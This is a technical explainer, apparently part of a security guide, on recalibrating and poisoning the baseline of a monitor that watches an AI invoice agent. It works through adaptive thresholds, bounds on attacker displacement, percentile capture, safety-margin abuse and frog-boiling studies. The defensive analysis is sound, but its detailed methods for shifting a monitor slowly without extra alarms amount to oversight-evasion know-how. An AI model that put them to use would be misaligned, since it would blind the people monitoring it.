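After the merger, the invoice agent's old threshold of 64 records produces 65 alarms a day, so the company has to replace it. The company must decide when to recalibrate, which tasks to admit to the new baseline, and whether a person has to approve the result. These choices determine how easily an attacker's data could enter the baseline.

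### When to recalibrate

The simplest trigger for recalibration is a schedule, such as the first of each month. Scheduled recalibration picks up changes that nobody recorded, and staff know when to expect the work. But if the merger takes effect the day after a monthly recalibration, reviewers face about 1,650 extra alarms before the next one. A schedule also moves the baseline in months when there is no reason to, so the behaviour of a slow attack can become part of the baseline without anyone having decided to accept it.

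The team can also recalibrate after a recorded change, such as a new model version or an edited prompt. The record gives a reason for the new behaviour and a start date for collecting new data, so the window doesn't mix two versions of the agent. One day of tasks is enough for a rough threshold, but a few days are safer because agents often make extra tool calls just after a change. This method misses silent updates by the provider and changes in customers' invoices, which never appear in the record. If an attack begins in the same week as a model update, the team may also mistake the effects of the attack for those of the update.

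A drift alarm catches unrecorded changes and leaves a stable baseline alone, but it is a poor reason to recalibrate automatically because it does not show whether the change is harmless. In the earlier example of a 1% daily rise, a CUSUM chart raised an alarm after about five days. If each alarm reset the reference to current behaviour, the chart would raise about 18 alarms over the 90 days, and each reset would accept a further rise of about 5%. The long rise would then be recorded as a series of small, closed incidents.

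A recorded change can therefore start work on a new baseline straight away, while a drift alarm should start an investigation, which may lead to recalibration. A scheduled review can then look for slow changes that the other two missed.

### Which tasks to admit

Leaving flagged tasks out of the new baseline seems cautious, since some of them may be harmful. But if the software then takes the 99th percentile of what remains, the threshold falls even when the agent has not changed. The first threshold has 99% of tasks below it. The next is the 99th percentile of those 99%, so only 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, of all tasks lie below it. If each window contains only tasks completed since the last recalibration, the alarm rate after k recalibrations is

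1 − 0.99^(k+1)

| Recalibrations | Threshold (records) | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 10 |
| 1 | 56 | 20 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 |
| 12 | 36 | 122 |

After 12 recalibrations the alarm rate is about 12%. A team that recalibrates monthly would reach that rate in a year, and one that recalibrates weekly in three months.

Excluding tasks above the threshold from the baseline also prevents the threshold from rising, because every task included is at or below the old threshold. After the merger, the threshold would fall from 64 records to 62, when it should rise to 96.

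*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a one-round version of this problem. Its method removes the top 2% of calibration scores in case they include undetected anomalies. If τ is the share removed and τ′ is the share of anomalies in the calibration data, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises from the target α to α + τ + τ′. With a 1% target and no anomalies in the data, removing 1% of the scores gives a limit of 2%, which matches the first recalibration in the table.

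One remedy is to rank flagged tasks above all the others without using their values. If 10 of 1,000 tasks raised alarms, the 990th smallest value is still the 99th percentile, and the threshold does not change. If 65 raised alarms, the 99th percentile falls among them, and the software cannot set a threshold until someone reviews them.

Admitting every task to the baseline avoids the falling threshold but lets harmful tasks in. In *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), when anomalies made up 5% of the reference data, the false-alarm rate dropped from its 5% target to about 0.9%. The anomalies had taken up the highest ranks, so a new observation had to be more extreme to stand out. The paper calls this failing safe because it leads to missed discoveries rather than false ones, but in a security monitor a missed detection is usually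 the worse mistake. The paper also warns that deliberate contamination of the reference data can instead push the false-alarm rate above its target.

The remaining option is for reviewers to admit flagged tasks that they judge harmless. Their mistakes in one direction matter surprisingly little. If they wrongly exclude a fraction r of harmless flagged tasks, the alarm rate after each recalibration is

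new rate = 1% + 0.99 × r × old rate

which settles at 1%/(1 − 0.99r). With r at 10%, the rate settles at 1.1%, and even with r at 50% it only reaches about 2%. Wrongly admitting harmful tasks is more serious, and reviewers who look only at alarms will never see harmful tasks that raised none. Time is also limited. At five minutes per alarm, the usual ten take 50 minutes a day, but the 65 after the merger take more than five hours, just when the team most needs careful review.

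Software could make the admission decisions instead, but a detector that judges new data against its own earlier decisions can become much less accurate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this on images, text and documents. One type of detector keeps a library of suspected anomalies, adds the most unusual part of each batch, and scores new items partly by their resemblance to the library. When a batch contains no anomalies, the detector adds ordinary but slightly unusual items to the library, and then scores similar items as more suspicious. When anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, ordinary items soon made up more than 90% of the library. The detector's AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with a version that never updated.

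Thresholds set once on training data and never updated produced false alarms 19.4% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Balachandran judged each candidate against a frozen set of normal examples, never against the library, and ordinary items then made up at most 11% of the library. Even with this safeguard, updating the library did not improve detection in Balachandran's tests. An invoice team could similarly judge new tasks against a fixed reference, as long as the reference still resembled legitimate work, which it would not after a merger.

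Balachandran also proves that no method can always separate harmless drift from contamination without labels, because the two can produce identical data. If anomalies make up 5% of the data, a detector that keeps false alarms to 10% under drift can catch at most 69% of the anomalies in the worst case.

### Thresholds that adjust after every task

A threshold can also move a little after each task, with no separate recalibration. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). They designed it to produce forecast intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time even as conditions change. In a monitor, an alarm corresponds to a value outside the interval.

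ACI compares each task with a percentile of recent data, but changes which percentile it uses. With a target alarm rate α, it flags task t if the record count exceeds the 1 − α_t percentile. It then updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the task raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. An alarm lowers the level, which raises the threshold. A task without an alarm raises the level and lowers the threshold, but by a much smaller amount.

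Gibbs and Candès prove that over T tasks, the share that raise alarms differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof is short. If the level falls below zero, the threshold is infinite, so there are no alarms and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, every task raises an alarm and the level falls. The level therefore stays within a narrow range. Each alarm lowers it by a fixed amount and each quiet task raises it by a fixed amount, so the total decreases and increases must nearly balance. This holds wherever the data came from. For the invoice agent, with a 1% target and the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the alarm rate must be within 0.7 percentage points of the target after a month and within 0.05 percentage points after a year.

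In tests on stock prices, ACI kept coverage close to 90% through periods in which a fixed level failed, including the collapse of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. But γ = 0.005 is too large for a 1% target. Three alarms in a row would push the invoice agent's level below zero, and for roughly the next 100 tasks the agent could read any number of records without raising an alarm. A smaller γ avoids this but weakens the guarantee.

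Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the threshold itself, a method they call quantile tracking:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α)

ACI is a special case of this rule, and direct tracking avoids ACI's infinite thresholds. If all scores lie between −b and b, the share of alarms over T tasks differs from the target by at most (b + η)/(ηT).

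Suppose the invoice team tracks the logarithm of the record count with η = 0.015. Each alarm raises the threshold by about 1.5% and each quiet task lowers it by 0.015%, so 99 quiet tasks cancel one alarm, the balance needed for a 1% alarm rate. After the merger, the threshold climbs from 64 records to about 96, which takes 27 extra alarms, about 20 of them on the first day.

### Why an on-target alarm rate is no protection

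The guarantee holds for any data, so it also holds during an attack. Adding up the tracking rule over a period gives

alarms above target = (final threshold − initial threshold) / η

with both thresholds as logarithms in the invoice example. The alarm rate stays near its target because every excess alarm raises the threshold and makes further alarms less likely. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, compares treating such an alarm rate as evidence of safety to treating balanced accounts as proof that nobody stole anything.

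Atarmla works out how many alarms a change produces in total. A sudden, lasting jump of size δ causes about δ/η extra alarms, however long it lasts. After that, the alarm rate returns to normal. A steady rise of c per task gives an alarm rate of

α + c/η

no matter how far the behaviour has already moved. (The rise must be slower than η(1 − α) per task, or the threshold cannot keep up.) In Atarmla's simulations, which had a 10% target, a sudden jump of four standard deviations briefly pushed the alarm rate to 26%. A gradual change twice as large never pushed it above 14%.

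With η = 0.015, the attacker from the first section, who increases the agent's record count by 5% a week, would raise the alarm rate from the expected 10 a day to only about 10.5. Over a year, that adds 169 alarms to the expected 3,650, while the threshold rises from 64 records to about 800.

| Step size η | Extra alarms after the merger | Alarms per day during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | 10.05 |
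| 0.015 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 14.6 |

A smaller step makes the attack more visible and the merger more expensive. Atarmla shows that no step size avoids both costs.

A team could detect the attack from its 14 extra alarms, even though a normal month has 300. A tracking threshold corrects itself, so by Atarmla's formula the monthly total varies by only about 3.5 alarms, which makes 14 a clear signal. If alarms were independent, the total would vary by about 17 either way and the extra 14 would not stand out. In one of Atarmla's simulations, a detector that used the correct variation caught a slow drift in all 40 runs, while one that assumed independence caught it in none. It is simpler to watch the threshold itself, since the number of excess alarms equals the threshold's movement divided by η.

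Still, legitimate growth at the same speed would move the threshold in the same way, and Atarmla proves that this ambiguity limits every detector that relies on the same scores. If a monitor must tolerate legitimate changes of up to 5% a week in either direction, it cannot reliably detect an attack of up to about 10% a week. Legitimate counts might be falling by 5% while the attack adds 10%, which would look like permitted growth of 5%. This is a worst case, but an attack of 5% a week would look like permitted growth even if legitimate counts were steady.

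Letting only harmless alarms raise the threshold would help, but someone has to decide which alarms are harmless. If the software ignored all alarms and still lowered the threshold after each quiet task, the threshold would drop by about 14% a day.

### Later versions of adaptive thresholds

Most later work tries to make the threshold more accurate from task to task, since the original guarantee covers only the long-run average. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that a threshold with a constant step never settles, even when the data are stable. They let the step shrink over time, so that the threshold converges on the right percentile and the long-run guarantee still holds. After a suspected change, the step can be reset to a larger value. For a security monitor, this reset has the same problem as automatic recalibration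 after a drift alarm, because the threshold adapts fastest when someone should be investigating the change.

*Conformal PID Control* adds two corrections to quantile tracking, one that reacts to the accumulated error and one that forecasts the next scores. In a test on predictions of COVID-19 deaths in California, the original 80% intervals contained the true number in only two weeks of a ten-week stretch, while the corrected intervals contained it in seven. A similar forecast might raise the invoice agent's threshold before each quarter-end. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several of these controllers, because fast ones tend to oscillate after a change and slow ones lag behind it.

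Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a method can keep the average error rate over T observations close to its target on any data, within a margin proportional to 1/√T, and still be about as accurate as an ordinary conformal threshold when nothing changes. A tighter margin makes the threshold less accurate at individual moments. Their algorithm uses the ordinary threshold and overrides it only when the running total of errors is about to break the limit.

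These methods improve forecasting, where the outcome shows whether the predicted interval was right. An alarm usually has no such outcome to check it against, so alarms caused by an attacker can raise the threshold just as alarms caused by a merger can.

### Testing and approving a new baseline

For an agent that handles customer records, a safer design has software propose a new baseline and a person accept it:

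1. Calculate the proposed baseline from admitted data, and record the reason for the change, the dates covered and the agent's version.
2. Run it beside the old baseline on the same new tasks for a week or so, with the old one still in force.
3. Have a person review the differences, then approve or reject the proposal.
4. Store both baselines, so that the team can restore the old one if the new one turns out to include harmful behaviour.

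An approved snapshot is a fixed reference that a person has reviewed and accepted. After the merger, the proposed threshold of 96 flags 55 fewer tasks a day than the old one. Approving it would exempt those 55 from review, so the reviewer should read a sample of them first. The team should also run both baselines on past incidents and simulated attacks. An attacker who copies 80 records in one task would trigger the old threshold but not the new one.

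The reviewer needs to see how far the baseline has moved from its starting point, as well as the latest change. Twelve monthly increases of 5% might each look harmless, but together they raise the threshold by about 80%. A later section covers caps on automatic changes and ConfGuard, which calibrates over whole trajectories.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for deciding when an AI system should spend more computation or call in a human, propose a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

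D = probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcomes are broad categories such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a human or authorising an action. Abbas and colleagues suggest estimating D on a regression set (a stored collection of test requests) and also testing each update on new requests that differ from the usual ones. Someone should inspect the requests that raise D above zero, although they don't necessarily indicate a problem.

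Suppose the invoice team runs two versions on 200 stored invoices, and the new version pays 6 that the old one escalated. D, the share of outcomes that differ, is then 3%, and the reviewer has six cases to read. Since agents vary from run to run, the team should also run the old version twice to see how often its outcomes differ between runs. If no outcomes differed between the two versions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 tasks a day. The same calculation works for two baselines, with "alarm" and "no alarm" as the outcomes, and gives a D of 5.5% in the merger example.

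Abbas and colleagues point out that D misses changes in content when the category stays the same, and they recommend scoring correctness separately. For example, if both versions pay an invoice but the new one pays the wrong account, D doesn't change. RADE is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well D works in practice.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes working software that tests updates automatically. It monitors coding agents by comparing each user prompt with short reference sentences about good and bad working habits, so it scores what users ask for, not what the agent does. When a user marks an alert as wrong, the software multiplies the weight of the "bad" sentence that caused it by 0.7 and adds the prompt as a new "good" example. When a user marks an alert as right, it multiplies that weight by 1.1 and adds the prompt as a new "bad"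 example.

Before adopting this feedback, the software tests the old and proposed reference sets on 100 prompts, half good and half bad. It accepts the proposed set if AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and labels anything in between "marginal". It records changes to the reference sentences in a tamper-evident log.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same test is sound, but this test is too small to measure such small gains reliably. With 50 good and 50 bad prompts, there are 2,500 pairs to rank, so a gain of 0.005 means correcting about 13 pairs. A single bad prompt moving past 13 good ones would produce that gain. The test also covers all the feedback at once, so a harmful example could get through alongside several useful ones.

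Wang had also used the same 100 prompts to improve the reference sentences. Adding ten examples based on prompts the system had misclassified raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.923, but Wang acknowledges that the higher figure does not show how the system would do on new prompts. The abstract reports 0.83 on a separate test set, although the body of the paper says those results are still to come. The invoice team can avoid this problem by reserving some tasks and past incidents only for testing baselines, and replacing them once they have influenced a decision.

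## Working out how far an attacker could shift the baseline

A team deciding how closely to review a proposed baseline needs to know how far an attacker could have moved it. The team can calculate this for simple estimators, such as an average or a percentile. The answer depends mainly on how much of the admitted data the attacker controls and whether the software admits extreme tasks.

### What the attacker knows, controls and can afford

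A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. The best-developed one for moving baselines is in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012). Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detection method and its exact state throughout the attack, since security shouldn't depend on keeping the method secret. They also assume that the attacker can add data but cannot alter or delete stored data, and that the first baseline is free of attack data.

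Someone who sends invoices to the invoice agent fits this description fairly well. They can write text that makes the agent read more customer records, but they cannot edit the log. They probably know less than Kloft and Laskov assume, because they do not see record counts, although they might learn something from which invoices are held for review. Overestimating the attacker is the safer error here because it makes the results cautious.

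The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of admitted data that the attacker controls. If the attacker is a supplier who sends 50 of the day's 1,000 invoices and the software admits them all, ν is 5%. If the software rejects some legitimate invoices, ν rises even though the attacker sends no more.

The attacker can also trigger only a limited number of alarms before someone investigates. Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, attackers facing a chart with a rolling reference can spread a given shift over so many windows that the extra alarms become negligible. This works only if enough agents take part and the shift stays below a ceiling that depends on the system.

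These calculations don't cover an attacker who disguises harmful behaviour as normal without changing the baseline, or one who causes so many false alarms that staff switch the monitor off.

### When the attacker controls all new data

Kloft and Laskov analyse a simple monitor that averages its past observations to get a centre and raises an alarm when a new observation is further from it than a fixed distance r, which they call the radius. For the invoice agent, the observation can be the natural logarithm of the record count. The centre then corresponds to 20 records and the threshold to 64, so moving up by one radius multiplies the record count by 3.2.

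The displacement D is how far the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction, measured in radii. The radius stays fixed, so the threshold moves with the centre. At D = 1 the centre is at 64 records and the threshold at about 205.

The monitor discards observations beyond the radius, so the attacker gains most by placing each one exactly at the edge. If the baseline began with n observations and never discards any, the first attack observation moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i of them,

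D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Each observation counts for less than the one before. In a window of fixed size n, every attack observation keeps its full weight of 1/n, so

D = i/n

The table gives the number of attack tasks needed when n is 1,000.

| Displacement | Invoice threshold | Tasks needed if all data is kept | Tasks needed with a finite window |
|---|---|---|---|
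| 1 radius | 205 records | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 2,100 records | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 21,500 records | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping all the data looks much safer because new data hardly moves the baseline, but this also slows its adjustment to legitimate changes. A baseline with 1,000 days of history would need another 1,000 days after the merger to move halfway to the new average. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large finite window as a compromise. With 30,000 tasks in the window, an attacker would need 90,000 attack tasks to shift the baseline by three radii, which is 90 days of the invoice agent's entire output.

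Kloft and Laskov's i/n result is for a rule that removes the current average whenever a new observation arrives. An ordinary rolling window removes its oldest observation instead and can move faster, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. At first, each attack task replaces a legitimate task from before the attack, which pulls the centre up further than replacing an average that has already risen. If the software recalculates the centre after every task, moving it three radii takes only about 1,700 attack tasks. If it recalculates once per full window, the move takes 3,000 again.

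In simulations by Kloft and Laskov, an attacker could still move the centre at a steady rate when each new observation replaced the stored one it most resembled, even though attack observations would then tend to replace each other. The simulations used 100 stored observations and between 2 and 100 measurements. With many measurements, the centre moved faster than under the average-removal rule.

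Kloft and Laskov give a rough explanation in the preprint. Each stored observation occupies its own region, and a new observation in that region replaces it. If n equal regions fill an accepted space of radius r, each has a radius of about r/n^(1/d), where d is the number of measurements. With n = 100, that is a tenth of r for two measurements but about 95% of r for 100 measurements. In the second case, a single replacement can reach most of the accepted space.

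### When legitimate data pulls the centre back

An attacker rarely controls every task. Suppose a share ν of admitted observations comes from the attacker, and the rest average out at the original centre. An attack observation sits one radius beyond the current centre, so it adds 1/n to D. A legitimate one pulls the centre back by D/n on average. The expected change per observation is therefore

(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n

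The pull grows with the displacement until it cancels the push. Setting the change to zero gives the ceiling that Kloft and Laskov prove:

expected D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement cannot exceed this ceiling, however long the attack lasts. With ν = 5%, the centre moves about 61% of the way to the ceiling during one window's worth of tasks, and 94% during three.

| Attacker's share ν | Highest expected D | Invoice threshold (64 before the attack) |
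|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 66 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 68 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 86 |
| 50% | 1 | 205 |
| 80% | 4 | 6,700 |

A larger window delays the attacker and reduces random variation around the expected value, but it does not lower the ceiling. At ν = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's formula puts the standard deviation of D after a long attack at no more than about 0.024 radii for a window of 1,000 and 0.004 radii for a window of 30,000.

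The formula can also be turned round to find the share an attacker needs:

ν ≥ D/(1 + D)

The invoice agent can read 80 records without an alarm only if the threshold rises by 0.19 radii, which requires the attacker to control at least 16% of admitted tasks. For 200 records, the attacker needs nearly half. A team can do this calculation for each harmful action it worries about and compare the result with the share of tasks that its largest supplier could plausibly control.

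The proof assumes that legitimate behaviour does not change. If a merger changes it, the ceiling applies to the distance from the new legitimate average, so an attacker can move the baseline by up to ν/(1 − ν) radii in addition to the merger's shift.

### When the monitor rejects legitimate data

As the centre moves, some legitimate observations behind it may fall outside the radius. If the monitor rejects them, they no longer pull the centre back, and the attacker's share of the admitted data grows. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit the share of legitimate observations that the monitor may reject to α. If rejections exceed this limit, the monitor returns to a safe earlier state.

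Rejections below the limit help the attacker in two ways. They weaken the pull by up to a factor of 1 − α. They also leave the remaining legitimate data lopsided, because the monitor rejects observations on the far side first, and this adds at most α(1 − ν) to the push. Balancing push and pull again gives

expected D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 1%, the ceiling is 0.063 radii instead of 0.053, so a strict limit on false alarms keeps the attacker close to the simpler bound.

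The invoice agent's monitor raises alarms only for high record counts, so legitimate tasks cause fewer alarms when an attacker pushes its threshold up. A limit on false alarms would therefore never stop the attack, and the simpler bound applies almost unchanged. If a monitor raises alarms in both directions, the limit can block recalibration when the company needs it. The merger raised the alarm rate to 6.5%, so a limit of 1% would have suspended recalibration at that point.

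### A test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on real web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 requests at random and described each by the three-byte sequences it contained. For the attacks, they used 20 known exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. In each attack, they tried to move the centre until the monitor accepted one particular exploit.

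The first test gave the attacker full control. The window held 250 requests, and the radius left 0.1% of them outside. For each new request, the monitor removed the most similar stored one, which is the removal rule that is hardest to attack. All 20 attacks succeeded after overwriting only 2% to 35% of the window, or about 5 to 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the difficulty of building valid web requests with exactly the desired properties.

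The attacks were this cheap because the exploits already looked fairly normal. In a second test with 1,000 requests, they lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. The formula D/(1 + D) converts those distances into the share of traffic an attacker would need:

- 5.5% for the closest exploit
- between 6% and 10% for four others
- between 13% and 15.2% for the remaining fifteen

Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks for the most distant and the closest exploits, varying the attacker's share of the traffic. The formula predicted that the attack would need a share of 15.2% for the most distant exploit, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the closest, the predicted share was 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The formula is therefore accurate for this kind of monitor, at least on traffic that was otherwise stable.

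Kloft and Laskov point out that 5% or more of the traffic to a busy website would be expensive to generate. For an invoice agent with 1,000 tasks a day, 5% is only 50 invoices, which makes it a much easier target. The required shares also depend as much on the exploits as on the monitor, and would be much higher for a team whose most worrying action lies several radii outside its baseline.

### Why the 99th percentile is easier to capture

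Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed because operators usually set it by hand and a radius learned from data would give the attacker another target. Their ceiling does not cover the invoice agent, whose threshold is a rolling percentile computed from the data.

Statisticians compare estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate to an extreme value. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) gives a breakdown point of 0% for the mean and 50% for the median. A single extreme value can ruin the mean. Kloft and Laskov's average is safer than an ordinary mean only because the monitor rejects anything beyond the radius.

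For a percentile written as a fraction p, *When large n is not enough* (2015) gives a breakdown point of

min(p, 1 − p)

which is 1% for the 99th percentile. With 1,000 tasks in the window, only ten lie above the threshold. If the software admits everything and an attacker supplies 11 tasks with very large counts, they cannot all fit above it. The threshold then takes a value that the attacker chose.

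Less than 1% can still do some damage. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider the usual measure too pessimistic, because it counts only contamination that makes an estimate useless. They ask what share of the data would have to change to move the estimate by a given amount, and conversely how far a given number of changed observations could move it. For the invoice agent, the attacker's tasks fill some of the places above the threshold, so it moves up to

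the percentile 0.99/(1 − ν) of the legitimate tasks

| Attacker's share ν | Highest possible threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 records |
| 0.5% | 72 records |
| 0.9% | 94 records |
| 0.99% | 128 records |
| More than 1% | Whatever the attacker chooses |

These figures are for a perfectly smooth distribution. In a real window of 1,000 tasks, random variation would hide the difference between the first two rows.

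Capturing the percentile this way causes alarms, because each very large task exceeds the current threshold. Sending all 11 in one day would roughly double the usual ten alarms. But the next threshold again leaves only ten tasks above it, whoever they came from, so the attacker's tasks displace legitimate ones from the alarm list. If three of the ten come from the attacker, only about seven legitimate tasks will raise alarms after recalibration. An attacker who adds three more tasks a day after each recalibration could therefore capture the threshold at the fourth one, with no more than about 13 alarms on any day. (This assumes that each window contains only tasks since the last recalibration.)

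Such an attack works only if nobody reads the alarms. A reviewer who did would find a growing number of tasks with implausibly large record counts, up to twelve a day by the end. Anyone tracking legitimate alarms separately would also see those alarms disappear.

### What a safety margin allows

The attack fails if the software admits to the baseline only tasks that raised no alarm. The threshold then cannot rise, even if the attacker controls every task. But as the previous section showed, the threshold also falls over time and cannot rise to accommodate a merger.

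One way to stop the threshold falling is to add a safety margin, for instance by setting each new threshold 10% above the 99th percentile of the unflagged tasks. This works rather well for the invoice agent when nobody is attacking. The threshold settles at about 58 records, with 17 alarms a day. After the merger, it can also climb again, from 64 records to about 84 over eight recalibrations.

An attacker can use the same margin. If slightly more than 1% of admitted tasks read just under the current threshold, the 99th percentile stays there and the new threshold is 10% higher. After k recalibrations the threshold is

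64 × 1.1^k

The threshold doubles within eight recalibrations, reaching about 137 records. After a year, it would be about 200 for a team that recalibrates monthly and above 9,000 for one that recalibrates weekly. Unlike the attack on a baseline that admits everything, this one raises no alarms, because every attack task stays below the threshold in force at the time.

The size of the margin affects only how fast an attacker can raise the limit. At 5%, doubling it takes 15 recalibrations instead of eight. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) sets its limit at 1.05 times the largest value in its normal data, so that the limit never flags that data, and notes that such limits can be recalibrated on a sliding basis. For an agent, a margin over the largest value would be riskier than one over a percentile, because a single unflagged task near the limit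 would be enough to raise it.

The baseline can keep rising because each recalibration measures its allowance from the previous one. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors maintenance agents, likewise finds that steps within a rolling admitted interval add up. A 10% margin over a fixed reference would cap the baseline at about 70 records.

### The attacker's share for one agent and for a group

The calculations so far assume that the attacker is one sender among many. An attacker might instead take over the agent, for example by planting an instruction in its stored memory or in the description of a tool that it reads before every task. Nearly all of that agent's data then comes from the attacker. At ν = 99%, Kloft and Laskov's ceiling is 99 radii, which offers no protection. The agent's recent history cannot be used to work out what it would have done without the attacker.

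An attacker's share of a baseline also depends on how finely the team divides its baselines. A supplier that sends 12 disputed invoices a day controls 1.2% of the invoice agent's tasks but half of its 24 daily disputes. Even one dispute a day is about 4% of that group, four times the 1% needed to control its 99th percentile. Separate baselines make ordinary monitoring more accurate, but they also make it easier for an attacker to supply a large share of a group's data.

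Pooling data across similar agents has the opposite effect. Suppose the company runs 50 invoice agents, each with 1,000 tasks a day, and computes one baseline from all of them. If an attacker takes over one agent, ν falls from nearly 100% to 2%. How much this helps depends on the estimator and on which tasks the software admits:

| Estimator | Before the attack | Highest value at ν = 2% |
|---|---|---|
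| Ordinary mean, all tasks admitted | 22.7 records | No limit |
| Centre of logarithms, tasks beyond the radius rejected | 20 records | 20.5 records |
| Median, all tasks admitted | 20 records | 20.3 records |
| 99th percentile, all tasks admitted | 64 records | No limit |
| 99th percentile, only unflagged tasks admitted | 64 records | 64 records |
| The same with a 10% margin | 64 records | No limit over many recalibrations |

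The centre and the median hardly move, but 2% of the data is still twice the share needed to control the 99th percentile. If every agent supplied the same amount of data, the pool would need more than 100 agents before a single compromised one supplied less than 1%. An agent that tripled its number of tasks would supply 5.8% of the data instead of 2%.

The team would easily notice an attacker taking over the pooled percentile if it counted each agent's alarms separately. The pool normally produces about 500 alarms a day, ten from each agent. If the compromised agent began reading huge numbers of records on every task, it alone would raise 1,000 a day. Once its data determined the threshold, the other 49 agents would raise almost none. A single total for the whole pool would show the initial surge but not which agent caused it, and an attacker who gradually increased the number of records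 the agent read could avoid the surge.

The 2% figure also assumes that only one agent is compromised. Fifty agents with the same role probably share a model, a prompt and a set of tools. If the attacker's instruction is in a tool description they all read, every agent changes at once, and ν for the pool is as high as it was for the single agent.

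## What experiments on slow baseline shifting have found

Kloft and Laskov's formula accurately predicted the results of their own attacks on web traffic, but they tested only one simple kind of detector, on traffic that was otherwise stable. Other researchers have tried to shift detectors for internet traffic, industrial plants and groups of language models. Gradual attacks often worked, though some took far more effort than others, and an early study found industrial detectors almost impossible to shift.

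### Early attacks on network monitors

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested poisoning on a detector that monitors traffic on many high-capacity links in an internet backbone. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation across the links, such as a group of links that all get busy in the afternoon. It treats those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them.

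An attacker can make traffic on a link vary more than usual by sending junk traffic, called chaff, over it. If this happens while a PCA-based detector is collecting training data, the extra variation may be learned as normal, and a later attack on the same link will then fit the normal pattern. Rubinstein and colleagues evaluated three schemes for poisoning the training data and found that poisoning substantially increased the attacker's chance of avoiding detection. They also developed a defence.

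A companion paper, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, compares short attacks with longer, gradual ones, called Boiling Frog attacks. In the gradual attacks, the attacker had to send much less chaff, and the attack took only moderately longer. Even small attacks undermined a detector that otherwise worked well.

The invoice agent's attacker has a similar choice between speed and visibility. Suppose the attacker can affect every task and the software recalibrates weekly. Doubling the record count takes about 14 weeks at 5% a week, with 13 alarms a day instead of the usual 10. At 10% a week, it takes about 7 weeks, with 16 alarms a day. The slower attack keeps daily alarms closer to the usual number but causes almost as many extra alarms in total, about 290 compared with about 320.

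*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012, first presented in 2009) describes an attack on a very different target, network coordinate systems. These systems place computers on a virtual map, where the distance between two computers estimates the delay between them, so the delay doesn't have to be measured for every pair. The file-sharing program Azureus used such a map. Malicious computers can distort the map with false information, so earlier researchers had proposed filters that discard outliers.

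The frog-boiling attack defeated these filters. In experiments, it disrupted the map more than previously known attacks did. Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that outlier detection alone cannot secure these systems.

A coordinate map has little in common with PCA, which suggests that the weakness doesn't come from either method's details. Outlier filters, like the invoice agent's rolling threshold, limit the size of each step but not the total shift, so the same weakness probably affects agent monitors whatever statistic they use.

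### Two conflicting studies of industrial detectors

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. Its detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggered an alarm. The software regularly retrained the network, but only on new readings that had raised no alarm.

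The data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore on which researchers had staged 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai chose ten in which the attacker falsifies a sensor reading, for example by reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. Their simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could send false readings from one sensor. The attacker succeeded only if the retrained detector raised no alarms on either the attack or normal data.

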